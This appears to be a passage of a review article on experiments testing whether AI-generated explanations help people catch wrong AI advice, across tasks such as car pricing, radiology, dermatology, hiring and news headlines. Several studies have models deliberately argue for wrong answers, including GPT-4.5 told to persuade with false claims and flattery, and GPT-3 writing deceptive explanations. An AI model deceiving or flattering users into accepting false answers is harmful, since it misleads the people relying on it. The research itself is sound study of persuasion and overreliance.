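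Half of the participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. They all saw a table of facts about the person or student and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was wrong on roughly a quarter of the incomes and a third of the students. One group got no explanation. The other three also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

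One of the students was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class, had missed only two days of school and wanted to go to university. These facts would support an AI's prediction that the student will pass, but the student may still fail. A reader who checks the AI's explanation against the table would find nothing wrong with it.

Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy.

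This combination is slightly odd, because following an AI that is usually right should improve people's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and wrong predictions, their accuracy should rise by two points. Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more, so this gap shrank.

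That fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they present the results in a graph, without a formal test. A two-point change in accuracy would also be hard to detect with 40 people in each combination of task and explanation.

Explanations did not make participants more accurate in this experiment even though everyone got feedback, which Berger and colleagues suggest makes explanations helpful. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, and there may have been little to learn if the explanations of good and bad predictions read alike. Because everyone got feedback, the experiment can't show whether explanations would have done more harm without it.

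### How a combined score can improve without better error-catching

Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car advice gives the clearest published figures for wrong advice. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 listings each, with photographs, technical details and an asking price. All the participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers. They decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had already determined the right answers.

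The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was wrong on 4 of the 16. All participants saw the model's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. In each half, only some participants saw explanations, which were one or two sentences long.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect on overall accuracy |
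|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% | +3.5 points |
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% | −0.6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 65.4% | +2.9 points |

In a planned test, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", which they measured as the share of final decisions that were correct (p = 0.025, one-sided test). But as the table shows, the whole gain came from the three quarters of cases in which the advice was right.

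A participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, well above the average in any group. When participants went against the AI, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Explanations made them go against it less often, which helped their scores even though they caught no more errors.

For wrong advice, the odds ratio for rejection with explanations versus without was 0.91 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). If the rejection rate without explanations is 40%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 32% to 44% with them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations helped people catch errors, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a moderate harm. The effect of explanations on acceptance also didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

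These figures combine the two ways of presenting the advice. The simplest comparison of bare and explained advice is among people who saw only the overall verdict. They rejected 43.8% of wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 40% when it came with one. Among people who also saw the separate verdicts, the figures were about 36% and 35%.

The separate verdicts were more clearly harmful than the explanations. Across all participants, showing the verdicts lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (odds ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.57 to 0.99). When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see them rejected 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. This suggests that extra information about an AI's reasoning can reassure people when it seems to confirm the answer, without alerting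 them when it doesn't.

To hide the disagreements from people who saw only the overall verdict, the researchers barred GPT-5.1 from using contrasting language in its overall explanations. It couldn't write, for example, that the car looked well kept but had a high mileage for the price. This may have made the explanations less useful, because such a sentence might have helped a buyer decide whether to doubt the verdict.

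### Correcting a score instead of rejecting it

In the experiments so far, people chose between two answers. When the advice is a number, they can also follow it partway. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0 to 100, with an algorithm's scores as advice (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*). Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low.

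Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. People could check these explanations, though they were not in ordinary language. For the wrong scores, the researchers had also shifted the bars downwards. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English counting strongly or somewhat against them, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected such mismatches to help people notice the errors.

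People noticed that something was wrong, since their own ratings were on average 26.9 points away from the wrong scores and 14.7 points away from the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no detectable difference for accurate scores. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better.

The effect is small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing a chart and moving away from a wrong score. That correlation implies a p-value of about 0.01, but the direct comparison gives 0.003, so the printed statistics are slightly inconsistent. The result is significant either way, though this analysis was not one of the researchers' main tests.

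It is also the least favourable result for explanations. In the experiments with Theta and with used cars, people at least accepted more correct advice when they saw explanations. Here, people who saw explanations did no better on the accurate scores and corrected the wrong ones less. But every error was in the same direction, and the charts repeated the error, so the result may not apply to explanations that differ when the AI is wrong.

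### Effects on wrong advice

| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected, bare → explained | Size and uncertainty of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, three datasets | Lower with explanations | – |
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | 21.8% → 17.2% | −4.6 points; no interval published |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 31.8% → 23.1% | −8.7 points; no interval published |
| Marusich and colleagues, predictions | Lower with explanations | Shown as a graph |
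| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 40.0% → 37.7% | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants | Smaller corrections with charts | Correlation −0.17; no interval published |

People did not catch more errors in any of these experiments when an explanation came with the advice. The results all lean towards people catching slightly fewer, although in the used-car experiment the difference could easily be chance. The experiments differ in their tasks, their AI systems and how often the advice was wrong, so their agreement is more convincing than any single result.

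Explanations probably make members of the public more willing to accept advice without making them much better at telling when it is wrong. In the two experiments that gave explanations in words and have separate published percentages for right and wrong advice, people mostly gained more when the advice was right than they lost when it was wrong. Explanations can therefore be worth having when the AI is usually right and its errors do little harm.

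The main exceptions are probably explanations in which the reader can see the mistake. People rejected more wrong answers when Theta contradicted itself than when its explanation was consistent. Explanations also helped people catch errors in an experiment with logic questions.

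## Does professional skill protect people from a well-explained error?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task. A trained person should be better able to find the flaw in a bad explanation. A local diving instructor, for example, might well know that Theta was wrong about the water depth at Port Royal.

Skilled people may catch more of an AI's errors, whether or not it explains its advice. They may also be less swayed by an explanation. Few studies of professionals can separate these two effects, because few report results on wrong advice both with and without explanations.

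### Doctors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses in their own words. Some worked alone, and the rest received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats.

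The plain format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list format gave the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The step-by-step format gave a chain of reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues generated the advice separately for each format, so GPT-4 was sometimes right about a patient in one format and wrong about the same patient in another.

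| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists rejected | 69–75% | 20–37% | 70% |

The ranges are there because the published figures separate advice with a correct explanation from advice with an incorrect one.

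Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. It did help them more than the list, but not more than the plain diagnosis. Radiologists rejected about 72% of wrong diagnoses in the plain format and 70% in the step-by-step format, based on a calculation that combines the published figures.

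Most or all of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from correct advice. In the step-by-step format, GPT-4 was right slightly more often, and radiologists followed its correct advice more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

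The comparison for wrong diagnoses is imprecise because it uses five patients in one format and four in the other. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent gives a range from a 14-point fall in rejection to a 10-point rise.

The list did much worse. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, but radiologists still mostly went with the first. Some of the gap could be because GPT-4 got different patients wrong in each format, though it looks too large for that to explain all of it. Long training evidently didn't stop these doctors from accepting a wrong diagnosis at the top of a well-presented list.

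### The public, medical students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the public and doctors. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants judged each photograph with and without an AI, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation in words from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

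| Change in the public's accuracy with the AI | Prediction alone | Explanation in words |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The paper prints these changes with per cent signs, but they are percentage points. For example, it describes a rise from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%.

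The explanation in words raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The extra loss on wrong predictions is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. It is 4.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3) in Xu and colleagues' model, which adjusts for differences between participants.

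The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph in their own words, with up to three diagnoses allowed. Working alone, they put the right condition first 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient and suggest that they checked the explanations against medical knowledge that the public mostly lacked.

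That may be right, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. And a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis accepts an error without becoming less accurate. We would need to know how often the doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They labelled participants "deferential" if those participants gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the label also covers someone who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then chose a different wrong one. So the gap may partly arise because doctors are better at finding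 the right diagnosis, rather than because they resist bad advice better.

The explanations in words didn't make the doctors more accurate than the prediction alone did. Accuracy rose 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The explanations did help doctors match their confidence to their accuracy better than when they worked alone.

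Specialists have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation (p = 0.013). Each score is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless cases. The scores combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so, as in the used-car experiment, the gain could come entirely from dermatologists following correct advice more often.

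Some evidence from breast imaging suggests that training protects doctors from automation bias in general. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias were less than a tenth as high among trainee radiologists at the higher of two training levels as among those at the lower level. Only 20 trainees took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

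### When professionals are no better at the task

Professionals with relevant training can still be no better than other people at the task in an experiment. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups studied a short guide to praising students effectively, which recommends crediting effort rather than ability. They then judged whether tutors' messages followed it.

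GPT-4 gave a verdict on each message, and 4 of every 20 verdicts were wrong. Each participant saw some verdicts with written reasons and some without.

| | Tutors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected, bare → with reasons | 34.0% → 25.0% | 24.5% → 20.3% |
| Right advice accepted, bare → with reasons | 79.4% → 84.4% | 86.6% → 88.5% |

When the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, the tutors caught more errors than the other group but also rejected more right advice. They were less willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong. Discrimination (d′), calculated from the rates of caught errors and rejected right advice, was about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the others.

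Written reasons made people accept more wrong advice (p = 0.004 for both groups together). The tutors seem to have been affected at least as much as the others. Their rejection rate fell by 9 points, compared with about 4 for the other group, and d′ fell slightly in both groups. The tutors did pay attention to the reasons, since they spent about 10 seconds on each message with reasons and 6 on each message without.

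This suggests that a professional background is not enough to protect people from a well-explained error. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the tutors were no more accurate than the others when they worked alone. They were also young, with an average age of 22.

The same problem affects an earlier comparison in personnel selection. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) asked 370 students and 242 human resources employees to judge whether job applicants met a list of criteria. Participants had up to 45 seconds for each two-page CV and saw unexplained advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a colleague made little difference.

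The students rejected 57.6% of the wrong advice, and the human resources employees rejected 55.9%. In both groups, people who received no advice were right 68.2% of the time. The employees averaged three years' experience in human resources, and about half of the students had some too, so the two groups may not have differed much in skill.

Cecil and colleagues then tested explanations, but only on students. Two experiments used heatmaps of the words in the CV, and another used a bar chart of how fully the applicant met each criterion. None of the explanations significantly changed the odds of rejecting wrong advice. The odds ratios, compared with no explanation, were 1.26, 0.75 and 1.07. Removing the time limit in the second heatmap experiment didn't make the explanations useful. The charts made students more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

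These experiments therefore can't show whether explanations help or mislead experienced recruiters. They do suggest that working in a field for a few years isn't enough to make someone better at catching an adviser's mistakes.

### Decisions that depend on judgement

Many professional decisions, unlike a diagnosis, can't eventually be checked against a right answer, so a skilled person may find it harder to say that an explanation is wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied such a decision at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. They had 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners assess 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare. The screeners decided which proposals were good enough to advance to the next stage.

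GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners saw the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a written rationale, or no AI advice. Either kind of advice made them 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal.

The rationales made no difference to how often screeners followed advice based on objective criteria, which concern checkable facts. When the criteria were subjective, screeners followed advice with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than advice without one. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. "Expert", though, meant someone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These experts know what the organisation is looking for, but they don't necessarily know much about healthcare.

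Following advice more often is harmful only if the advice is bad. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that screeners followed advice more often when it came with an explanation, but made no better decisions than with the advice alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, which compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. In that comparison, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without an explanation. Explanations made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they rejected more proposals that the panel would have let through.

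The earlier version found that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than no advice, while the newer one found a benefit only for bare advice. Neither found that explanations improved on bare advice. Wright gives no figures for the additional wrongful rejections. "Wrong" has a weaker meaning here than in the radiology experiment, because the panel's view of a proposal is itself a judgement.

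Professional knowledge doesn't help much if people spend their time on the explanation instead of the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested an AI tool for planning nurses' shifts and found that explanations drew users' eyes away from the shift plan. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted the advice.

A professional's existing beliefs can also affect how they use an explanation. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used an algorithm to predict which jobseekers would be unemployed long-term. Some counsellors also saw how much each factor had contributed to the prediction, which in certain cases made their decisions worse. Wan and colleagues suggest that when a factor conflicts with what a counsellor already believes, an explanation can draw their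 attention to that factor and away from other relevant information. These explanations were numerical, so a written rationale might work differently.

### Skill at the task and experience with AI

Skill probably helps people catch errors when it lets them reach a sound answer on their own. Comparisons of doctors with medical students and of more and less advanced trainees both weakly support this. There is much less evidence that skill stops an explanation from making people more likely to agree with the AI. Written reasons influenced tutors and MIT Solve's experts about as much as other people. In the most favourable result for explanations, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made better use of correct advice than those who saw the plain format, and rejected about as many wrong diagnoses.

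Experience with AI is separate from professional skill. A radiologist who has never used a language model may know enough to spot a wrong diagnosis, but not know that these models can argue fluently for one. A programmer may have learned to expect confident mistakes from using the models every day, but still be unable to read a scan.

Lane and colleagues make a similar distinction between expertise in a field and expertise in working with AI. They recorded screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who engaged more with advice to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. They see this as early evidence that knowing how to work with AI makes people more critical of its advice. But clicks measure how closely someone examined a recommendation, not how much experience they have with AI. People who already doubted the advice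 may have clicked more to look for reasons to reject it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that, among participants who saw text explanations, those without experience of AI gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones about twice as often as those with it. This suggests that familiarity with AI could matter as much as knowledge of the subject. However, the participants with experience of AI may also have been better at the task or more confident in their own answers, which could explain the difference.

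## Why can an explanation make a wrong answer easier to accept?

In most experiments so far, people accepted wrong advice slightly more often when it came with reasons. This is puzzling, because the reasons should give people a chance to spot the mistake.

Researchers have proposed several causes. People may not read the explanation, or the explanation may make the AI seem more competent than it is. The answer may have settled their doubts before they read the explanation. Or they may judge an argument more by how it sounds than by whether its reasoning is correct. To show that any one of these is a cause, researchers have to vary it at random and keep everything else the same, and few have done so.

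### People may not read the explanation

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes an accidental test of this. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. The researchers meant it to catch people who weren't taking the task seriously, but 87% of participants missed it.

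That figure probably makes people look more careless than they were. The instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read on. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. Participants who decided quickly were also no less accurate than those who took longer.

Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first answer as when it didn't. This matters most when the person and the AI have made the same mistake. The explanation may then be the person's best chance of noticing it, but they have little reason to read it closely because the AI agrees with them. Participants rejected the AI's advice when it matched their first answer in only 0.68% of cases. Skimming can still be sensible, since checking an explanation takes time.

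People who ignore an explanation completely should catch as many errors as they would with the advice alone. If people don't read explanations, that can account for why the explanations don't help, but not for why people would accept more wrong answers. An explanation can only have that effect if people at least notice it.

The explanations in this experiment do seem to have affected people. Among participants with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation (95% interval 2 to 22). When given text explanations, these participants switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones.

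However, the researchers tested bare advice in a first round and text explanations in a second, with a different AI system. The second system's mistakes may have been harder to spot, so the text may not have caused all of the extra switching.

### Trust and responsibility

Seeing how an AI reached its answer could help someone notice that the answer is wrong. But the explanation could also lead the same person to check less carefully, by making the AI seem competent or making the outcome feel like the AI's responsibility.

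Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this idea with 200 people who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time. About half of the participants saw how much each feature of the car had counted towards the AI's estimate, which is not an explanation in ordinary language. After the last car, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

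The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits the association between two variables into a direct part and indirect parts that run through other variables. They calculated the size of each indirect part by multiplying the associations along its route. The outcome was how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

| Route from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Calculation | Association |
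|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through the AI's perceived responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Direct, with trust and responsibility held constant | – | −0.255 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly protects people from wrong advice, but that greater trust and a shift in responsibility outweigh this benefit. The figures are consistent with that account but can't establish it, because the researchers randomised who saw an explanation, not how transparent the AI seemed, how much people trusted it, or who felt responsible.

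Other accounts also fit the results. Participants rated the AI only after finishing the task, so those who had often followed it may have justified doing so by rating it as competent. Some people may also like AI, and therefore rate it highly and follow it more. The researchers tested a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, and it fitted almost as well as their own. They did not report one in which following the advice came first.

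The direct benefit of perceived transparency is especially doubtful. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent adopted slightly more wrong advice (a correlation of 0.139). The association becomes negative only after the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant, which in effect compares people who trusted the AI equally but found it more or less transparent. The data contain little information for that comparison because trust and perceived transparency rose and fell closely together (a correlation of 0.774). The negative association is also only just significant (p = 0.045).

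The randomised comparison is simpler, and its result is less striking. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of 0.105 with adopting wrong advice. By a rough calculation, people who saw explanations gave up about 1.14 right answers each, compared with 0.85 for those who didn't. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14).

Perceived transparency appears to account for very little of that gap. Explanations raised it only modestly (0.192), and multiplying this by the total in the table gives about 0.03. A better test of the responsibility route would be to tell a random half of participants that they will have to justify their decisions, and see whether explanations do less harm in that group.

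### An answer can remove doubt before any reasons appear

Some of the harm may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

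In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the last, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 35% of the time without the AI and 1% with it. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with the AI.

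People who had access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a right one.

People seem to have copied most of the answers they saw. The researchers used 18 prepared answers, three for each question, and two of them, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, would have counted as right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored up to 11% on average, close to the 9.2% that people scored.

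Most of these answers were one or two fluent sentences, often with invented details, and gave no reasons. One said that the pirate ship in the Asterix films has a boar's head on its bow and called this a recurring feature of the series. Such details can make an answer sound well informed without giving any evidence for it. A few answers came closer to giving a reason, such as the claim that a character's wavy hair was a popular style in the 1930s, when the film is set.

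Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare these answers with shorter or better-argued ones, so their experiments can't show what an explanation adds. The experiments do suggest that advice with hardly any reasons can remove most of people's willingness to admit they don't know. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, explanations made people even more confident in wrong answers.

People resisted more of the AI's wrong advice when money was at stake. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those who saw the AI's answer automatically were right 14.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% without the incentive. They also declined to answer 7% of the time instead of 1%, but they still did much worse than people without the AI.

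### Arguments can persuade people who were already right

People who are unsure of their own answer have little basis for rejecting an AI's. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to talk people out of answers they felt sure about. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability. For each student, the researchers then picked a question the student had answered correctly and very confidently (95% on average), and had an AI recommend the wrong answer.

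About half of the students discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for the wrong answer. The rest saw a single line stating that the wrong answer was correct. Of the students who had the conversation, 42% gave up their right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line.

Before this, the same adviser had advised each student on four other questions, and was either right on all four or wrong on all four. Only some students learned the right answer after each question.

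| Students who gave up a right answer | After a conversation | After a single line |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback, adviser previously always right | 67% | 25% |
| With feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Students who got feedback became much warier of an adviser that kept getting things wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students answered questions they were unsure about. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know often get no feedback on whether its answer was right, either.

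Of these experiments, the one comparing a conversation with a single line comes closest to testing whether arguing for a wrong answer persuades more people than just stating it, but a conversation includes more than an explanation. The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to persuade and allowed it to make false claims. It could also respond to objections and flatter the student. Across the experiments, models that opened with flattery had 2.5 times the odds of success, but flattery may not have been the cause because nobody randomised it. An ordinary written explanation would probably persuade fewer people.

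The conversations also had a large benefit. On the four earlier questions, among students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser, the acceptance rates were:

| Advice that students accepted | After a conversation | After a single line |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 81% | 25% |
| Wrong advice | 48% | 32% |

Conversations made students accept more wrong advice, but raised acceptance of right advice far more. Students' ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), calculated from these acceptance rates, was about 0.93 after conversations and −0.21 after single lines. An argument can therefore make people worse at rejecting errors while making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison of d′.

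Some of the improvement may depend on people being able to argue back, because a model can concede during a conversation, which a written explanation can't do. Across all the experiments, the models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations, and a true one in only 1 out of 1,467. On one question, GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half of its day-10 size on day 5 rather than day 9, and it gave up more than half the time.

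Students' own knowledge also seems to matter. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones mainly among people who had been confident in their first answers. People who had been unsure found true and false arguments about equally persuasive.

### Do wrong explanations persuade because they sound good?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used written explanations, which makes the experiment easier to compare with ordinary AI advice. In it, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. The researchers chose at random who saw explanations.

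To produce wrong explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…", or gave it a true headline and had it complete "This is FALSE because…". They generated several explanations for each headline and chose the most relevant and least repetitive ones.

| Change in belief caused by wrong advice (1–5 scale) | Verdict alone | Further change with an explanation |
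|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Both further changes are statistically significant. Adding the explanation increased the harm from the verdict by nearly half. The researchers measured belief rather than whether people accepted or rejected the verdict, so these figures don't directly measure how many errors people caught.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly be due to the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point if the AI says the headline is true, but can lower it by three if the AI says it is false. The result is therefore weak evidence that wrong explanations are more persuasive in themselves.

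Trust doesn't seem to account for the extra effect of explanations here. People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by a wrong verdict without an explanation, but adding an explanation did not have a detectably larger effect on them than on others. This is some evidence against trust as the mechanism in the car-price experiment, though both teams measured trust after the task.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, did not find this persuasive effect. They had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call a "bogus" explanation for each prediction. The researchers created these explanations by picking a line of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to explain why it pointed to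 a win or a loss.

Of the 40 people who saw these bogus explanations, 7 followed the AI against their own first answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. The share was 7.5 percentage points lower with explanations, with a rough 95% interval from 25 points lower to 10 points higher. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in an average of 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. The experiment is too small to show whether bogus explanations make people more or less likely to follow the AI.

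Participants also had good reasons to ignore this AI. They had listened to part of each song, while the AI supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Several said that its explanations were plausible but that it didn't have enough information. By chance, the group with explanations had also got more answers right before seeing any advice (70% compared with 63%), so they had less reason to defer to the AI.

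Yet among the 31 people who completed the trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI. If explanations can raise trust without making people follow the advice, higher trust in another experiment doesn't show that trust misled people.

### Which causes have experiments shown?

The best-supported claim is that adding an argument to a wrong answer can make people more likely to believe the answer. Jones and colleagues and Danry and colleagues each randomised whether people received an argument. One study presented it as a conversation and the other as text.

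The reasons an explanation can make a wrong answer easier to accept are mostly inferred. People clearly spend less time on advice that agrees with them, but nobody has shown how many errors this causes. The evidence that trust and responsibility play a role comes from ratings, which the researchers did not randomise. Anchoring on early advice could also contribute, but most of these experiments asked people for a first answer before showing them any advice.

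It is also unclear how much people respond to an argument's form and how much to its content. Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations were less persuasive, which suggests that content matters. But the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, which could account for some of the difference. A better test would give people the same wrong answer with a sound-looking argument, with equally long and fluent text that contains no reasons, or with no explanation. If the text without reasons persuaded people as well as the argument did, form alone could mislead them.

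## When does an explanation expose the error?

A user can accept the AI's answer, work it out alone, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort, while checking takes some. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort involved, often without realising it. An explanation should therefore lead more people to check the answer, and catch more errors, when checking is much easier than working the answer out. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither.

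Vasconcelos and colleagues think so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list takes about as much work as estimating the calories yourself.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

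The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four possible exits led out of each maze. A simulated AI named an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more advice in general. A later experiment with 114 new participants again found less overreliance with drawn paths in large mazes.

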